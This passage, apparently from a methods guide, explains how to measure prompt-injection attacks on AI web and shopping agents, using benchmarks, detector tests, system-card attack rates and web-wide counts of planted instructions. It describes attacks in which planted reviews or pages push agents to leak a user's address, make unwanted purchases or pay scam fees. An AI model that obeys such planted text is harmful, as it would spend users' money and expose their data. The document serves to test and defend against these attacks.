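More capable agents lose this accidental protection, but training against attacks may give them real protection. Of the agents tested in WASP, o1 was the best at ordinary tasks and completed the most attacks, and AgentDojo reported a similar pattern in 2024. Yet Saban's audit found that two much more capable models followed no planted instructions in its web tasks. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tested agents that control robots, overall attack success rose from 72 to 94 percent as GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort went from low to high. However, that total includes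 harmful requests from users, and planted instructions succeeded at similar rates, 82 to 91 percent, in all five settings tested.

An evaluator can measure the confound directly by giving the agent the attacker's task as an honest request. For the shopping agent, the user would ask it to open the delivery calculator and submit a made-up address. If the agent does this in 95 percent of runs, it is probably resisting the attack when it doesn't send the real address in an attacked run. If it succeeds in only 20 percent, the attack test is weak evidence of what a better model would do.

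### Runs that never reach the attack

Weak agents may also fail before they see the planted text. Wang and colleagues tested this in StakeBench, their shopping benchmark, with reviews that tried to make an agent buy a different product. The attack succeeded in 70.8 percent of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page, and in 97.2 percent when it started at the planted text. After reading the runs, they attributed the difference to agents that failed before reaching the text. If they are right, the agent reached the text in about 73 percent of the runs that started from the home page (70.8 divided by 97.2).

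Runs in which the agent never saw the attack should therefore be counted separately, not as cases where the agent resisted it. In the invented figures above, the address reached the reviewer in 6 percent of all runs but in 7.5 percent of the runs in which the agent saw the review. The first figure estimates how often the attack will succeed in real use, provided the agent is as likely to see the review there as in the test. The second figure measures how easily the review misleads the agent.

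Utility under attack needs the same treatment. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), a paper on training web agents in simulated websites, let an attacker model decide in each run whether to request planted text. The final agent's completion rate was 23.9 percentage points lower with the attacker than without it. The drop was 31.9 points in the runs where the attacker requested planted text.

The evaluator can separate these runs using the record of what the agent received. Comparing two agents only on the runs that reached the review also has a drawback, because the better agent will reach it in harder tasks, so the two sets of runs will differ in task difficulty as well as in the agent.

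### Whether the user's task survives, and who is harmed

StakeBench, published in June 2026, applies each of 22 attack templates to 12 product categories, for 264 cases. Wang and colleagues tested two agents, NanoBrowser and Browser Use, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every case three times with each pairing of agent and model, for 3,168 attacked runs. Of these, 1,872 used indirect attacks, planted in shop content, which succeeded 41.67 to 68.59 percent of the time, depending on the agent and model. The other runs put the instruction into the user's own request. Those attacks succeeded 77 to 92 percent of the time, but they have little bearing on third-party content.

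For each indirect attack, the researchers record whether the attacker succeeded and whether the attack disrupted the user's task. The combination gives four outcomes, shown here with the kettle order:

| | User's task completed | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails** | Robust behaviour: the agent buys the kettle and does nothing else | Misaligned disruption: the agent gives up without buying anything |
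| **Attack succeeds** | Stealthy parasitism: the agent buys the kettle and posts the user's address in a public review | Compounded failure: the agent posts the address and buys nothing |

*WebTrap* (2026) similarly checks whether one run completes both the user's goal and the attacker's. A user who receives the right kettle has no obvious reason to look for a data leak, so stealthy parasitism may go unnoticed the longest.

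The published rates imply a minimum for how often an attack succeeded while the agent still completed the user's task. With Browser Use and GPT-5, attacks succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs and the user's task was disrupted in 19.2 percent. Even if attacks succeeded in every disrupted run, at least 33.8 percent of runs had both a successful attack and a completed task. The minimum was 31.6 percent for NanoBrowser with Gemini, 18.8 percent for NanoBrowser with GPT-5 and 8.6 percent for Browser Use with Gemini.

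Agents also fail tasks when they are not under attack, so the researchers ran a subset of the tasks on clean pages for comparison. Disruption was 16 to 27 points higher under attack.

These outcomes depend on detailed rules. In some cases, the user allows the agent to buy a different product if reviews recommend one, so buying the attacker's product counts as completing the task. Another attack tries to make the agent place three separate orders. If the agent places only two, the result counts as disruption rather than success, but the user has still paid for an extra kettle. An evaluator who cares about money should record the loss alongside the two labels.

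Wang and colleagues also compare attacks by who they harm. Attacks on sellers, such as false safety warnings that lead the agent to cancel an order, succeeded in 57 to 60 percent of runs and disrupted the user's task in 35 to 39 percent. Attacks on users succeeded in about 50 percent of runs but disrupted the task in only 19 percent, so checking only whether the agent completed the task would miss most of the successful attacks on users.

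The third party that attacks can harm is the platform, or the shop's website, which is harmed when agents obey fake official notices or skip its normal procedures. The researchers decided in advance which attack templates harm the platform, and every indirect attack on a user or seller has at least one platform-harm label. Most of the platform figures therefore cover the same successes as the user and seller figures. The exception is an attack tested in separate runs, which sends the agent around a chain of product pages so that it never completes the purchase.

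Success rates varied widely by goal, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5, reviews asking the agent to post the user's personal details in public failed in all 72 runs, while reviews that tried to bias its recommendation succeeded in all 72 runs. A user worried about privacy and a seller worried about unfair competition could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about GPT-5. With Gemini, the reviews asking the agent to post personal details succeeded in 44 percent of NanoBrowser's runs and 28 percent of Browser Use's.

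### Who or what decides

| Grader | Shows well | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the site's final state | Orders, settings and posts that changed | Data sent to another site, and harm undone before the end |
| Log of actions and requests | Downloads, submitted forms and outgoing data | Whether the data was genuine or the request had any effect |
| Language model judge | Whether the agent left its task and what it told the user | Details in long runs, and it may obey the planted text itself |
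| Human review | Ambiguous cases and other graders' mistakes | Rare events, because people can read only a sample |

To detect the leaked address, the evaluator needs the request log, because the agent sent the address to a different site and the shop's database would not show it. The evaluator should give the agent a unique fake address so that a search of the log finds it. For an unwanted order, the database is the better source. Huang and colleagues add the precaution of confirming before each run that the attacker's goal is not already true. Otherwise, an order left over from an earlier run could count as a successful attack.

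Evaluators who use a log to judge whether an attack succeeded still have to decide which logged actions count. For fake sign-in pages, Zhang and colleagues count a compromise as soon as the agent types any text, whether or not it submits the form. This is a cautious rule for passwords, since a hostile page could read them as the agent types, but it would overcount attacks that succeed only if the agent completes an order.

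Language model judges make mistakes. In StakeBench, GPT-5 labelled every run, and people independently labelled 1,584 of them, or half, without knowing which agent or model had produced each one. The judge agreed with them on 90.66 percent of labels for attack success, 89.74 percent for disruption, and 87.88 percent for irregular behaviour, such as going round in circles.

Disagreement on 9.3 percent of runs can shift the measured success rate by at most 9.3 points, and by less if missed attacks and false successes partly cancel. Browser Use's success rates with GPT-5 and Gemini differ by 0.9 points, which is too small to mean anything with this judge. NanoBrowser's differ by 26.9 points, and the judge's mistakes could explain at most 19 of those if its error rate was about the same for both models. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so separate agreement rates for each model would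 have helped.

Evaluators can reasonably use programs to check whether the harm occurred and a judge to decide whether the agent left its task or concealed what it did. People can then check every recorded success, if there are few, and a random sample of the failures. Checking only the successes would find the grader's false positives but none of the attacks it missed.

### Scoring a safeguard

A detector that flags every page will block every attack. In one test in *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), PromptArmor, which asks a language model whether a text contains a malicious instruction, came close to flagging every page. It flagged 88 percent of pages with hostile pop-ups, but half the test pages were harmless and its overall accuracy was 49.8 percent, so it also flagged about 88 percent of the harmless pages. PromptArmor detected 99 percent of WASP's attacks, but *WARD* gives no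 false-alarm rate for that test, so it is unclear whether PromptArmor recognized the attacks or again flagged nearly everything.

Liu and colleagues tested PromptArmor differently, on short pieces of text, and found almost the opposite. It flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless texts but detected just 28 percent of hostile ones, and none that lacked an explicit instruction. When there was an explicit instruction, detection varied by attack. PromptArmor detected 96 percent of one set of pop-ups but only 1 percent of another, where extra text obscured the instruction. When the researchers reworded WASP's attacks to remove explicit instructions, detection fell from 70 to 36 percent.

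Combining five text detectors and flagging anything that any of them flagged raised detection only to 31 percent. The combination falsely flagged 2.5 percent of harmless comments and issue reports. A page in that set contains 6.7 such pieces on average, so if the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm somewhere on the page is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 = 15.5%

An evaluator should therefore ask whether a published false-alarm rate applies to a sentence, a page or a whole task.

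Harmless pages also vary in how hard they are to classify. Ordinary web pages contain hidden form fields and notes for programmers, which can look like hiding places for attacks. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) added such elements to both hostile and harmless pages. Average accuracy across more than 20 detectors was 90 percent on pages with no added elements and 81 percent on pages with three.

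BrowseSafe++, the successor to that benchmark, contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each consisting of a hostile page and the same page without the attack. Most pairs are built around attacks found on real websites. Chen and colleagues, who developed it, gave current models the page code and a detection prompt. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 percent of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 percent, but the published scores imply that it detected about 80 percent of attacks, compared with 97 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A small detector detected 98 percent of attacks and flagged 1.35 percent of harmless pages, but it had the advantage of being trained on other pairs from the same collection.

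Detection scores can't replace testing an agent on user tasks, because a model may follow an attack that it can detect. Chen and colleagues also had the models carry out user tasks on the hostile pages. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an attack, it had flagged that page in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the attack on 20 percent of pages.

Researchers can see how much a detector hinders users only by running it alongside an agent on ordinary tasks. Cao and colleagues did this with 802 tasks from WebArena and an agent built on GPT-4o. The larger version of WebAgentGuard, an earlier detector, raised false alarms on 13 percent of the agent's steps and lowered task performance by 7.9 percent. The smaller version of their own detector, WARD, raised false alarms on 0.26 percent of steps and lowered performance by 0.37 percent. False alarms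 and lost performance are the right things to measure, though an independent test would be more convincing than one run by WARD's developers.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Test sets often contain as many hostile pages as harmless ones, which the open web presumably does not. Suppose that 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, an assumption to replace with measured figures where they exist. The shopping agent's detector catches 99 percent of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million pages:

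- 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 102. On a test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless pages, 99 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of pages that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Raising *d* from 99 to 100 percent would barely change the result. For half the alarms to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, or one harmless page in 10,000.

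If the agent reads 20 pages per task and false alarms are independent, 18 percent of tasks will have at least one false alarm. If the agent stopped at every alarm, its benign utility would fall from 85 percent to about 70 percent, even though only about 0.2 percent of its tasks involve a hostile page.

Whether the detector is still worth having depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a hostile page would mislead the unprotected agent 5 percent of the time and cost the user 100 dollars when it did. Catching 99 such pages would save 495 dollars on average, but the detector would also raise 9,999 false alarms. It is worth having only if the average false alarm costs the user less than 5 cents. That might be true if the agent skips one review and reads another, but not if it abandons the purchase.

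## Calculating and reporting attack success rates

The same labelled runs can produce very different attack success rates. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a browser test in which planted instructions succeeded in 3.7 percent of attempts and in 11 of 129 scenarios. With the company's strongest safeguards on, they never succeeded. Someone estimating how many users an attack would harm needs a different figure from someone asking whether a determined attacker could get through at all.

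### Three rates from the same runs

As before, the per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios broken at least once. The within-*k* rate is the chance that an attacker who makes *k* attempts on a scenario succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios. If *c* of *n* attempts on a scenario succeeded, the estimate for that scenario is

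1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* include no success. This is the calculation behind pass@*k*, with the attacker's success in place of the user's.

When every scenario gets *n* attempts, the within-1 rate equals the per-attempt rate and the within-*n* rate equals the per-scenario rate. More attempts can raise the per-scenario rate but never lower it, so it means little without the number of attempts.

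In the earlier example, 60 of 2,000 attempts on the shopping agent succeeded, with ten attempts at each scenario. The per-attempt rate is 3 percent wherever those successes fall, but the other rates depend on how they are spread:

| Where the 60 successes fall | Within 1 attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 scenarios, ten successes in each | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 30 scenarios, two in each | 3% | 11.7% | 15% |
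| 60 scenarios, one in each | 3% | 15% | 30% |

If the attack always succeeds in six scenarios and never in the rest, an attacker who has failed once gains nothing by trying the same scenario again. If the successes fall in 60 different scenarios, ten attempts at each scenario break ten times as many scenarios as one attempt does on average. If every attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of success, ten attempts would break 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 percent of scenarios, or about 53. The evaluator can compare that prediction with the actual count to see how concentrated the successes are.

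The formula treats attempts as interchangeable, which is wrong for an attacker who revises the text after each failure. In that case the evaluator should count the scenarios in which the attack succeeds within the first *k* attempts. If the search also stops at the first success, the scenarios that are easiest to attack get the fewest attempts, which makes the per-attempt success rate hard to interpret.

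### Where the successes fall

Professional red teamers, who are paid to attack systems to test them, supplied the attacks for Anthropic's browser test. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always saw the attack, kept them out of training, and used a program to check whether each attack had worked. The table gives the July results with the models' thinking mode on and no safeguards. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

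| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, of 129 | Prediction from equal, independent attempts | Successes per broken scenario, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 126.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 125.2 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 40.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 11.5 | 1.3 |

Opus 5 failed in about a quarter as many scenarios as predicted, but in those 11 scenarios the attacks worked about 43 percent of the time. An attacker given a random scenario would succeed on the first attempt 3.7 percent of the time. An attacker who knew the weak scenarios and could choose one would succeed more than ten times as often. Real attackers have some of that choice. A kettle seller, for example, can pick the page, wording and goal, and can practise on a copy of the agent, but cannot pick what the user asks for.

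The 43 percent is probably a little high, because the calculation includes only scenarios in which at least one attack attempt succeeded. This matters more for Sonnet 5, whose 13 percent average is close to the 10 percent minimum set by one success in ten attempts. New runs of the included scenarios would give a fairer estimate.

Attacks succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 9 against Sonnet 5, but across all attempts they succeeded four times as often against Opus 5. Opus 5's developers have a short list of repeatable faults to fix, while Sonnet 5's failures look more random and may be harder to reproduce.

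The per-attempt rate is the useful one for estimating harm to users, because many agents can read a single planted review and each reading is an attempt. However, the average rate is a poor guide to what any particular review will do. At Opus 5's rates, if 1,000 agents read a review, about 37 would follow it in an average scenario, compared with about 430 in one of the 11 weak scenarios.

Concentration also makes the average less certain. Treating Opus 5's 1,290 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Calculating it from the scenario averages, as for ordinary task success, gives at least 1.1 points. The approximate 95 percent interval then runs from 1.6 to 5.8 percent, about twice as wide as the interval that assumes independence.

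In two reported tests, attack success rates rose with repeated attempts, but more slowly than they would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the last two rates would have been 38 and 99 percent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, where the rate rose from 17.8 percent on the first attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th. With an independent 17.8 percent chance on each attempt, it would have passed 99 percent by the 24th, so some scenarios were evidently much harder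 to break than others.

### What zero successes can show

An attack rate of zero in a test is compatible with a true rate above zero. The usual way to say how far above is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which evaluators calculate directly from the binomial distribution. For zero successes in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is the rate *p* at which such a result would have a 2.5 percent chance:

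(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

The other 2.5 percent is allocated to the lower end of the interval. Someone who wants only an upper limit can allocate the full 5 percent to it, which gives roughly 3/*n*. For 140 trials, the upper limit is 2.6 percent under the first convention and 2.1 percent under the second, so a report should name the one it uses.

The 2.6 percent upper bound comes from Saban's audit, in which no attack succeeded in 140 runs. Including the omitted banking task brings the total to 2 successes in 158 runs and raises the upper bound to 4.5 percent. Both bounds assume that the runs were independent, although many shared tasks and templates.

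Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's "auto mode" on. This mode combines probes, which flag suspicious text before the model acts on it, with a classifier that blocks risky actions. The upper bound on the share of scenarios with a failure is about 2.8 percent. Entering all 1,290 attempts into the formula would give a misleadingly low bound of 0.29 percent, because the ten attempts on each scenario are not independent.

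Suppose that the agent always fails in 2 percent of scenarios and never fails in the rest. The chance that a random sample of 129 scenarios includes none of those 2 percent is 0.98¹²⁹, or about 7 percent, and making ten attempts at each scenario doesn't change it. If every attempt instead had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance of seeing no successes in those 1,290 attempts would be about one in 200 billion. The results in the table above suggest that real agents lie between these extremes, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios. The bound then applies to the share of scenarios in which an attacker could succeed within ten attempts.

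The Decoder presented the zero as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly immune to injection in Anthropic's own software. Auto mode seems to account for much of that result. Opus 4.8 failed in 81 scenarios without safeguards but in only one with auto mode on. The difference between zero and one failure in 129 scenarios is no evidence that either model is safer in that configuration.

### Attacks that the bound leaves out

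The formula also assumes that the tested scenarios are a random sample of those the agent will meet, but Anthropic selected its environments by hand. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic adds that it took the attacks from tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. The zero therefore covers only attacks prepared for an older model, and it puts no upper bound on what attackers could achieve by studying Opus 5 with auto mode on.

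Anthropic's coding tests show how far a new attacker can move a result. They use Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, on 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. In September, Gray Swan introduced a version of Shade that had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The scenarios stayed the same:

| Test of Opus 5 with thinking on | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, of 40 |
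|---|---|---|
| July, older Shade | 0.56% | 13 |
| September, older Shade, with fallbacks | 2.68% | 27 |
| September, stronger Shade, with fallbacks | 90.93% | 40 |
| The same, with probes on | 18.21% | 40 |

A "fallback" happens when a classifier for dangerous cyber or biology requests sends a request to an earlier model. In the September test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 57 percent of the requests that received a valid response. Fallbacks probably explain most of the rise in attack success rate from 0.56 to 2.68 percent, since Sonnet 5, which had none, stayed at 0.3 percent.

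No interval calculated from the older attacker's results would have come near 90.93 percent, because such an interval covers only random variation among the kind of attacks the evaluator tried, not the different kind a better attacker would use. Anthropic describes the new test as a highly permissive stress test, because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93 percent as a forecast, though someone attacking the shopping agent could also practise on the kettle order before posting a review.

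In this test, probes cut the per-attempt success rate by four fifths, to 18 percent, but at least one attack still succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. At that rate, an attacker needs between five and six tries on average. The probes are valuable if the developer notices repeated attempts and blocks the attacker, but they help much less if the attacker can practise where the developer cannot see.

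A success rate of zero can also result from safeguards filtering the sample. Attacks by the stronger Shade succeeded in 57 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1, but every success came through a fallback response by Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.13 percent, but those requests come from at most 40 scenarios, and a classifier had already diverted any requests it flagged as dangerous. The diverted attacks might have worked on Fable 5.1 if it had received them.

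### How a new test set moved the score

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which grew out of public competitions such as the one in March 2026. Gray Swan removes duplicates from the participants' attacks and keeps those that transfer well between models. The benchmark estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds in 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios. The attempts come from a stored collection, so an attacker who learns from failure could succeed more often than the 15-attempt rate.

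Opus 5's score within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent in July and 4.8 percent in September. Three things had changed:

- Gray Swan's test set grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, with material from a second round of competitions.
- Anthropic had tested the model without additional safeguards in July. In September it required Gray Swan to leave the standard blocking classifiers on, though it still left out protections specific to injection.
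- With the classifiers on, Opus 4.8 could answer some requests in place of Opus 5.

Anthropic does not report Opus 5 on the old attacks with the new settings, or on the new attacks with the old settings, so nobody can divide the rise between the two causes. Other models give a hint:

| Model | July test set, within 15 attempts | September test set, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
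| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The last September figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and is based on 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not fall back to a Claude model, also did worse on the larger set. For Fable 5, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded slightly less often on fallback responses (1.13 percent) than on direct ones (1.43 percent). The new attacks therefore probably caused much of the rise, but OpenAI's settings may also have changed.

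A few scenarios can account for a change of this size. If Opus 5 still averaged 2.0 percent on the original 28 scenarios, the nine new ones would have to average

(37 × 4.8% − 28 × 2.0%) / 9 = 13.5%

One new scenario in which an attack always succeeded within 15 attempts would add 2.7 percentage points to the 37-scenario average, almost all of the difference between July and September. Reporting the results by scenario would show whether that happened.

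On Anthropic's own browser test, Opus 5's per-attempt rate without probes fell from 3.70 to 2.09 percent in September, when the test had 110 environments instead of 129 and allowed fallbacks. Neither this drop nor the rise in the Gray Swan scores shows that the model changed, although someone who saw only one set of scores might conclude that Opus 5 had become harder or easier to attack over the summer.

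The September card also no longer reports scores for models that participants had attacked in the recent competitions, which makes the remaining scores easier to compare but leaves out some older models.

### What developers publish

Developers differ in which rates they report and whether they report any. The table below describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's September 2026 system cards and relies on a June 2026 VentureBeat comparison for Google and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, to which the September figures should not be applied. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's November system card, which has its own section on prompt injection.

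| Developer and date | Injection tests | Rates reported | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Coding, tool use, computer use and browser | Per attempt, per scenario, and within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Results with and without probes, or with auto mode in the browser |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Its own automated attacks, plus coding, tool use and computer use through Gray Swan | Per query, and within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | On for GPT-6 Astra's Gray Swan result |
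| Google, June 2026 | None published for Gemini 3 models | None | Not applicable |
| Meta, June 2026 | AgentDojo, for its open Llama models and tools | No rates over increasing numbers of attempts | Not compared |

Anthropic's reporting is the most useful of the four for a web agent because it separates browser results from the rest and shows how often the raw model fails. However, outsiders cannot rerun its private browser test.

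OpenAI's main internal figure is a "defender success rate" of 99.79 percent per query for GPT-6 Astra, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages do not give the probability of a breach in real use. If every query had an independent 0.21 percent chance of failure, an attacker with 100 queries would have a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance would be lower if failures were concentrated in certain queries, but the average alone does not show by how much. OpenAI also uses its GPT-Red attacker both to train and to test its models, so part of the improvement may be specific to that attacker.

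On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Astra had an attack success rate of 8.5 percent within 15 attempts, and Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0 percent on almost the same number of attacks. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled, whereas Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its injection safeguards and allowed fallbacks. These settings are unlikely to explain why Fable 5.1 did better, because removing Astra's safeguards would presumably not lower its attack success rate.

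Anthropic's cards include some results for Google and Meta models. Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent within 15 attempts in September, and Meta's Muse Spark had a rate of 16.5 percent on the smaller July set. Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. A buyer comparing shopping agents would be relying on figures published by Anthropic, a competitor of Google and Meta, without knowing exactly what Gray Swan had tested.

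### A reporting checklist

An evaluator should record the settings each run actually used as well as those requested, because the two can differ without anyone noticing. Gray Swan discovered in September that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default setting of Anthropic's service had changed. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's attack success rate without thinking went from 0.39 percent in July to a corrected 3.57 percent, though the later runs also allowed fallbacks.

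A success rate reported for one model can also include attempts that another model handled. In September's browser test without probes, 29 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8, the fallback model, had answered in 20 of those cases. By Anthropic's figures, Opus 4.8 handled only 11 percent of attempts, and attacks succeeded in about 17 percent of those, compared with roughly 1 percent of the attempts Fable 5.1 handled itself. Fixing the fallback could therefore help users more than training Fable 5.1 further. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

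Reporting how often an agent encountered an attack helps readers interpret an attack success rate of zero. In one OpenAI test, a browsing agent could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both found the board in at least 97.5 percent of runs. Astra interacted with it in 27 percent and never followed the instructions, while Sol interacted with it in 84 percent and followed them in 52 percent. Astra nearly always found the board, so failure to reach it cannot explain the zero.

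The checklist below uses the shopping agent example, in which 60 of 2,000 attacks succeeded, two in each of 30 scenarios. The evaluator should publish the checklist with benign utility and the number of successful attacks in every scenario, so that readers can calculate the other rates.

| Item | What to report | Entry for the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | Model, harness, settings used, and any fallback model | Version 2 of the agent, thinking on, no fallback |
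| Safeguards | Which were on, and the result without them | Card limit on, text detector off; a separate test covers the detector |
| Threat model | Who writes the text, where, and with what knowledge | A reviewer with three accounts who chose the reviews by practising on a copy |
| Attempts | Scenarios, attempts at each, and whether the text changes | 200 scenarios, ten different reviews for each, one run per review |
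| Exposure | How often the agent saw the text | 1,600 of 2,000 runs, so 3.75% of exposed runs succeeded |
| Grader | What counts as success and who checked it | A unique fake address in the request log; people checked all 60 successes and 200 failures |
| Intervals | Each rate with its interval and the method | 3% of attempts (2–4%, grouped by scenario); 15% of scenarios (10–21%, Clopper–Pearson) |
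| Date | When the tests ran and when the claim expires | January 11–22, 2027; expires April 30 |

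## Checking test results against deployed agents

The shopping agent's checklist lists an attack success rate of 3 percent, but an evaluator staged every attempt. To estimate how many users an attack will harm, the developer also needs to know how often the agent encounters hostile text on real pages, which products and settings people use, and how attackers change their methods when a new safeguard appears. Researchers have begun to count hostile pages and test publicly available browsers, but there is much less evidence about how attackers adapt.

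### How common planted instructions are

In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues published a count of prompt injections (planted instructions) on the public web. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the 27,860 matches, partly by hand. More than half were false matches, such as tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

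They also used two search engines for internet-connected servers to find more injections, which brought the total to 15,387. The table covers all of them, and one injection can have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect text or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in a form |
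| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Do something unrelated |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | Reveal the developer's instructions |

Most people who plant these injections seem to want AI systems to go away, and very few are after a user's data. Website operators planted 81 percent of the injections in Common Crawl. Comments and other user contributions accounted for only 220 injections on 127 pages, so the dishonest reviewer in the shopping agent's tests represents one of the rarest kinds of author in the archive. However, shopping was one of the few topics with elevated injection rates even among fairly popular sites.

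The count is a lower bound. Common Crawl has little content from behind logins, and it would miss injections that sites show only to AI agents. The phrase search also misses injections in images, in most other languages or in unfamiliar wording. A product description that merely flatters the product would not match any of the phrases.

Khodayari and colleagues then chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9 percent of runs with plain text and 1.1 percent of runs with the page code. Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was invisible to human visitors. Small models followed the instruction most often, in 8 percent of plain-text runs, while commercial models followed it in 5 of 800 runs across all four forms.

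Some of the low rates are misleading, because 20 percent of the runs with page code ended in an error, mostly when a page was too long for the model. These models also had no tools, so the figures do not measure how often an agent would have bought or sent anything.

Google searched Common Crawl for injections, using known phrases, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. In an April 2026 post, it reported mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few injections aimed at stealing data were crude, and the company saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. But injections in its malicious category rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The post doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or several thousand.

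### What security firms have seen

Security firms have since reported attacks aimed at agents that can make payments. These firms sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious, but they also see traffic that academics do not.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In one, attackers used a fake software documentation site to tell AI agents to buy a 3-dollar licence to fix an error. In the other, attackers imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the copy as the official address. The attackers filled their pages with popular search terms so that agents would find them.

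The company tested 26 models in a closed environment with no real money at risk. Four made the payment, but the company had given the agent a payment tool with no spending limit in order to measure the greatest possible exposure. Four out of 26 is not an attack success rate, because it counts models rather than attempts. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine, but no model did when the real site was among the pages it received. A test that shows an agent only the hostile page may therefore overstate the danger to an agent that compares sources.

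It is unclear whether the licence scam ever took money from a real agent. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requested. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's own post does not establish this. Evaluators who count incidents from such databases should read the original report behind each one.

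A research director at the firm told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because it fits within the spending limits people give their agents. If so, the shopping agent's card limit would not stop such a theft.

### Tests of browsers anyone can install

In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy stops one website from reading or changing another that is open at the same time. For example, if a shop's page has a frame containing an advertisement from a different site, the advertisement cannot read the delivery address the user types into the shop's form. But an AI agent that reads the whole screen might pass that address to the advertisement's site.

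*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports tests of seven browsers and browser extensions with built-in agents, conducted at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. The researchers built harmless test pages on two domains, each with different facts about an invented person called Alice, and asked the agents what animals Alice likes. The answer showed which pages an agent had read.

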